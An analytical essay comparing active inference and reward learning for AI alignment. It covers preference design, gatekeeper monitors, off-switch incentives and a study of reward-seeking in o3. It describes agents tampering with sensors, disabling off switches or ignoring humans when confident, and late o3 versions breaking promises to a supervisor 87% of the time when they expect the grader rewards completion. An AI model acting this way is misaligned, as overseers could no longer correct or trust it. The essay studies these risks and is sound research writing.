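In the standard programs for small agents, an engineer can open the array C and read what the agent prefers. Preferences are harder to read when an agent learns its own representations, as the pendulum agent of November 2026 did with a neural network whose features have no labels. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues favour simpler components, partly because they expect neural networks to make a model harder to interpret. The transparency therefore comes from using a simple, labelled model, and an agent could maximise evidence without one.

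An agent's stated confidence can also mislead. In the three-ball game, one agent favoured a wrong rule by odds of nearly nine million to one after six trials. An auditor could easily have read that belief but would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Goals with a limit

Friston and colleagues also favour giving an agent many preferences of different strengths rather than a single reward. The agent still adds these up into one score, but the risk term in G sets a limit that ordinary reward lacks.

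Suppose a designer wants a factory agent to make about 100 parts a day, and writes this preference as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Making 1,000 parts would score terribly, but it would also score terribly under a reward that peaked at 100. If output already varies in line with the bell curve, the risk is zero, so the agent gains nothing by controlling the factory more tightly. An agent that used the log-preferences as rewards would gain another 0.5 by removing the variation, and might seize control of the power supply to do it.

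This is an advantage when some variation in outcomes is acceptable, but it becomes dangerous when only one outcome is acceptable, as in the best-developed proposal for aligning an active inference agent.

### Well-being as evidence

Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model of the world, and harm as the negative of this. An aligned AI would infer the person's model and then act to keep the evidence high. They illustrate this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm.

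For the First Law, they give the robot a preference distribution over harm that makes low harm more probable than high harm, and they suggest one that falls off exponentially. If harm has levels 0, 1 and 2 and the preferences are proportional to exp(−harm), the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A plan that is certain to do no harm then has a risk of 0.41. A plan whose outcomes follow the preference distribution has a risk of zero, although it harms someone a third of the time. If the two plans are equally ambiguous, the robot chooses the harmful one.

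A steeper distribution greatly reduces this problem. With preferences proportional to exp(−10 × harm), the harmless plan has a risk of only 0.00005. But the designer can't set the probability of harm to zero, because every plan with any chance of harm would then have infinite risk, and the robot could not choose between such plans.

Another problem is that the definition of well-being treats welcome surprises as harmful. Someone who has learned to expect pain nine days in ten has a surprisal of 0.11 on a painful day and 2.30 on a painless one, so the formula counts the painless day as more harmful. A robot could also raise this person's "well-being" by making life monotonous. Separating what people expect from what they want would help, but Da Costa and colleagues treat expectations as preferences.

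They also warn that an agent that understands people well could use that to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might tell white lies or override an explicit order for someone's own good. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. Their proposal is conceptual, and they say no one has yet developed agents that can represent others with different generative models.

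### Gatekeepers in simulated traffic

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment and proposed a *gatekeeper*, a program that predicts the consequences of another agent's behaviour and intervenes when the risk is too high. The gatekeeper scores those consequences by free energy, using preferences that people specify. It keeps these preferences hidden from the agent, which should make them harder to game.

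The researchers simulated a highway with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic, and the other 12 started out driving aggressively. Gatekeepers monitored none, four or all of the aggressive cars. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, averaged its risk estimate with its neighbours', and switched its car to a cautious style if the average was too high.

Over 1,200 runs, cars that all had gatekeepers balanced speed, spacing and collisions better overall than cars that were always aggressive or always cautious. They crashed about as rarely as the cautious cars in the first half of a run, but more often than the cautious cars after that. When only four cars had gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than when none did.

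The experiment supports gatekeepers more than free energy. Because the gatekeepers could see everything relevant, Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms, leaving ordinary expected loss, discounted over time. A reward-based planner could have used the same score. The cars also followed fixed driving rules and could not learn, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding preferences prevents gaming.

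### When preferences go wrong

The gatekeepers' preferences depended on constants the researchers chose by hand, such as the target speed and the penalty for a collision. A designer can get these constants wrong as easily as a reward.

Some versions of active inference are particularly vulnerable to sensor tampering because they define preferences over observations. Suppose a cleaning robot prefers its camera to show a clean floor. Sticking a photograph of a clean floor over the lens produces the same observations as cleaning, so the risk term of expected free energy is the same, and the ambiguity term is zero because the photograph never changes. A preference for the floor itself to be clean would avoid this problem, provided that, in the robot's model, a covered camera gives no information about the floor.

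Encoding an agent's preferences as expectations can also make it too optimistic. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of an outcome with a log-preference of 3 and one with a log-preference of −3, while a safe option has a log-preference of 1. If the agent plans by assuming it will observe what it prefers and then inferring how this came about, it concludes that it would win the gamble 99.8 per cent of the time. It values the gamble at 2.31 and takes it, although the gamble's average log-preference is zero.

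Expected free energy avoids this mistake by keeping the forecast separate from the preferences. If the gamble's outcome counts as information, the gamble then has a G of −0.69 and the safe option has −1, so the agent chooses the safe option. The objection therefore applies to agents that use one distribution for both forecasts and preferences, or that let their preferences distort their forecasts.

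### Can curiosity do harm?

Da Costa and colleagues expect curiosity to make an agent cautious, because it would ask clarifying questions before acting. But experimenting on people also reduces uncertainty about them, and an agent that minimises expected free energy (G) would choose whichever option is more informative unless its preferences counted against that option.

Those preferences may be weaker than they look. If an agent gives a serious accident a preference of one in a million, its log-preference is only −13.8. A 5 per cent chance of the accident then lowers the agent's expected score by 0.69, as much as answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question raises it. The agent would therefore run an experiment with almost a 5 per cent chance of causing the accident to answer that question. Even with a preference of one in 10¹⁰⁰, it would accept a chance of up to 0.3 per cent.

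This has already happened on a small scale, in the two games where curiosity led the AXIOM agent into penalties.

Walters and colleagues suggest using the free energy of the future, which penalises information gain instead of rewarding it, for safety-critical applications. They would keep G for areas such as research, where exploration is more valuable. Their advice conflicts with the claim that curiosity makes active inference safe, and it seems sounder than that claim in settings where a mistake could kill someone.

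### Would the agent accept being switched off?

Friston and colleagues write that an intelligent system should generate observations consistent "with its own continued existence". This would be an alarming engineering goal. Suppose an agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to being on and 0.01 to being off. Being off then has a log-preference of −4.6, so the agent would disable its off switch unless doing so carried a penalty of about that size.

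A designer can leave survival out of an active inference agent's preferences. The mathematics of G doesn't prevent this, and neither does the physical principle, which describes things for as long as they persist but doesn't require a robot to value persisting. So the claim that self-preservation is built into every active inference agent is wrong.

However, an agent can have reasons to stay on without valuing survival. A robot whose goal is to fetch food can't do so when it is off, so it has an incentive to stay on, as does a reward maximiser. Da Costa and colleagues expect that a robot following their First Law might learn to protect itself, because it has to exist to prevent harm, but only when protecting itself doesn't conflict with preventing harm or obeying orders.

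Curiosity gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off that a plain reward maximiser lacks. In the two-door problem, an agent with no preferences scores −0.69 if it stays on and looks at the cue, and 0 if someone switches it off first. Lower scores are better, so it would avoid the switch. A preference against interfering with the switch could prevent this, but the designer would have to make it strong enough to outweigh the value of everything the agent might hope to learn.

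### Can a reward maximiser doubt its reward?

Another way to make an agent accept correction is to leave it unsure what people want. De Vries complains that standard RL has no principled way to do this. The complaint is fair for an agent that takes its reward function as given, but RL researchers have developed methods that treat the reward as unknown.

In *inverse reward design*, a robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer meant. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot rewards speed with only paved yards in mind, and the robot then comes to a flower bed. The designer would have written the same reward whether or not flowers mattered, so the reward is no evidence of whether they do. A robot that recognises this can go round the flower bed or ask.

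In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the robot proposes the action and lets the person decide whether to switch it off, the average is 1.5, because the person will stop it only when the action is bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

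This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good and thinks the person judges correctly four times in five, acting is worth 2.4 and deferring 2.1. The robot would then ignore the person, and if its confidence were misplaced, people could not switch it off when they most needed to.

Da Costa and colleagues' plan to infer people's preferences is similar to an assistance game, and Walters and colleagues say their framework can be translated into one. Active inference would give asking questions some added value even when the answer couldn't change what the agent did. But an agent can be designed to be uncertain about people's wishes in either tradition, and the limits of that approach apply to both.

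### Reward as a signal and as a goal

These arguments treat reward as an agent's goal. For a language model, reward is primarily a training signal that changes the model's parameters, and the trained model may end up with a different goal. For example, one game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been on the right during training.

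It is hard to tell whether a model has come to want reward, because a model that tries to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, usually behaves like one that does what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If both copies follow what they believe the grader prefers, the model is *reward-seeking*.

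The conflict matters because in earlier tests, the researchers had described only one party's preferences, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else agreed. To check the improved method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, although on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

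Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task:

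| Promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. This is strong evidence that a production training run can make a model more reward-seeking, but these versions had no safety training, and the increase in reward-seeking on the coding tests was small or uncertain in some settings. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3.

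Differences between training runs may explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that variety in training is one such pressure. In its toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety makes it dominant even if it starts out very rare. In 100 rounds of training in one environment, a habit suited to that environment and a habit of working out what the grader wants can both earn reward 100 times. If the rounds are spread over 100 environments, a habit suited to just one of them can earn reward only once, but working out what the grader wants can still earn it 100 times.

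Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several unintended motivations related to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. But reward training doesn't always make models less aligned. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded a small open model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and it improved on other alignment tests too. Their results with other models were much weaker.

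Writing preferences directly into an active inference agent avoids the risk that a grader will shape its goals in unintended ways. But on standard RL tasks, many of these agents are designed to prefer observing high reward, which gives them the same reason to tamper with the reward signal as the cleaning robot has to cover its camera.

The better argument for active inference is that people could see this goal before switching the agent on. With a small agent, an engineer only has to look at C. To find out what o3 was seeking in the coding tests, Højmark and colleagues had to train 36 altered copies of each version. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been enough, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.
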